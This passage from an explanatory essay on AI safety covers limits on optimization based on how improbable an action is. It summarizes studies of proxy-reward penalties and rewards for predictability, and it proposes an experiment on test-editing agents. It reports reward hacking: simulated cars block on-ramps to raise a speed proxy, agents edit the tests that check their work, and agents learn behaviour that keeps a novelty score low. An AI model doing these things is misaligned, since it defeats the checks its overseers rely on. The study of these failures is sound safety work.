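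*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found this pattern in a simulated diabetes treatment. The proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy slightly more likely than the base policy to give a little less insulin had a similar distribution of actions, but it usually left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

They propose comparing occupancy measures instead. An occupancy measure describes how often a policy visits each combination of state and action, with later visits counting for less. They also replace KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which is the average of

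(policy's visits / base policy's visits) − 1

over the states and actions that the policy visits. This is much harsher on rare use of very improbable plans. Choosing the one-in-a-million plan 1% of the time costs 0.08 nats of KL divergence but gives a χ² divergence of about 100.

Their guarantee assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the base policy. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

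true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

If r is 0.8 and the proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation, a χ² of 1 guarantees that the true reward has risen by at least 0.5 standard deviations. With a χ² of 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the policy might be worse than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can provide such a guarantee in general.

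The table gives the median true reward in four simulated environments, where higher is better. Figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visits | χ² on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
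| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

The second column supports the original hope, at least for outcomes. Without a penalty, the agents usually ended up in situations that the base policy hardly ever reached. To raise the average speed in the traffic simulation, self-driving cars blocked the highway's on-ramps by stopping there indefinitely, which human drivers almost never do. But the researchers used the true reward to find the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer couldn't do. The action penalty worked fairly well for traffic, even though it failed on glucose.

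For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the whole answer is one action, so the two kinds of penalty are the same. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. Part of the difference comes from averaging over steps. The dial's total KL divergence after 1,000 decisions is 5 nats, which would exceed a strict limit on the total. However, an agent may need a larger total to outperform people on a long task. Even 0.05 nats per decision adds up to 50 nats over 1,000 decisions, which is enough to make an outcome with a base probability of 2 · 10⁻²² certain.

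### When predictability earns a reward

Penalizing improbable actions also rewards predictable ones, and agents change their behavior to get that reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots to move while a sequence model learned to predict each action from the previous ones. The robots received more reward when the model predicted their actions well.

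Some of these robots held certain joints' control signals constant and switched others between two extremes. One walker pushed itself forward mostly with its left leg. The researchers note that the reward also encourages a robot to seek states in which its actions will be predictable, and to signal early what it will do later. On hopping, running and walking tasks, these robots earned roughly 75% as much reward as robots rewarded for action sequences that a standard file-compression program could shorten. The compression-based robots usually learned at least as fast as robots trained without a preference for simple sequences, so rewarding regularity isn't necessarily harmful.

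The sequence model in this experiment learned from the robot itself, so the robot's behavior could be predictable without resembling anyone else's. A fixed model of human behavior wouldn't adapt to the robot in this way, but the silent teacher shows that an agent can still find simple patterns that such a model predicts easily. A low novelty score is therefore weaker evidence of ordinary behavior when the agent was trained to achieve it than when it had no reason to lower the score.

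### An experiment with a known demonstrator

With human data, nobody can tell whether an imitator's one-in-a-million estimate for an action is an error or a correct estimate of rare behavior. Researchers could avoid this problem by having a scripted agent demonstrate the tasks. If the agent repairs software using the same tools as current agents but never edits the tests that check its work, then editing the tests has a true probability of zero, and any probability an imitator gives it is an error.

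They could train imitators on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million of these demonstrations, then test them in both familiar situations and simple new ones, such as an error message in an unfamiliar format. For each imitator, they would measure the surprisal, in nats, of switching permanently to editing the tests. A basic statistical estimate gives an event that has never occurred in n attempts a probability of about 1/n, so the surprisal should rise by about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in data. If Cohen and colleagues' argument is right, it should rise much less than that in the new situations, and a complicated forbidden plan should have a higher surprisal than a simple one.

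The next step would be to train agents on a reward that counts passing tests, including edited ones. Each agent should have a different kind of limit: a total KL budget, quantilization of whole plans, a χ² penalty on visits, or a KL budget relative to a cautious combination of several imitators. The agents should be compared at the same rate of honestly repaired programs, so that a method doesn't look safe just because its agent learned little. The tasks should range from about ten to 1,000 actions, since a total budget that suits a short task may be too tight for a long one.

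Improbability is a useful limit on optimization if some improbability budget allows most of the possible improvement in honest repairs but almost no edited tests, and the same budget still works in new situations and on longer tasks. It is not a useful limit for imitators of this kind if every budget that lets agents improve also lets them edit the tests, and more demonstrations don't make those edits less probable. Testing the quantilizer's limit requires many runs. Distinguishing a rate of one edited test in 10,000 runs from one in 1,000 would take about 30,000 runs, which should produce about three cases at the lower rate and 30 at the higher one.
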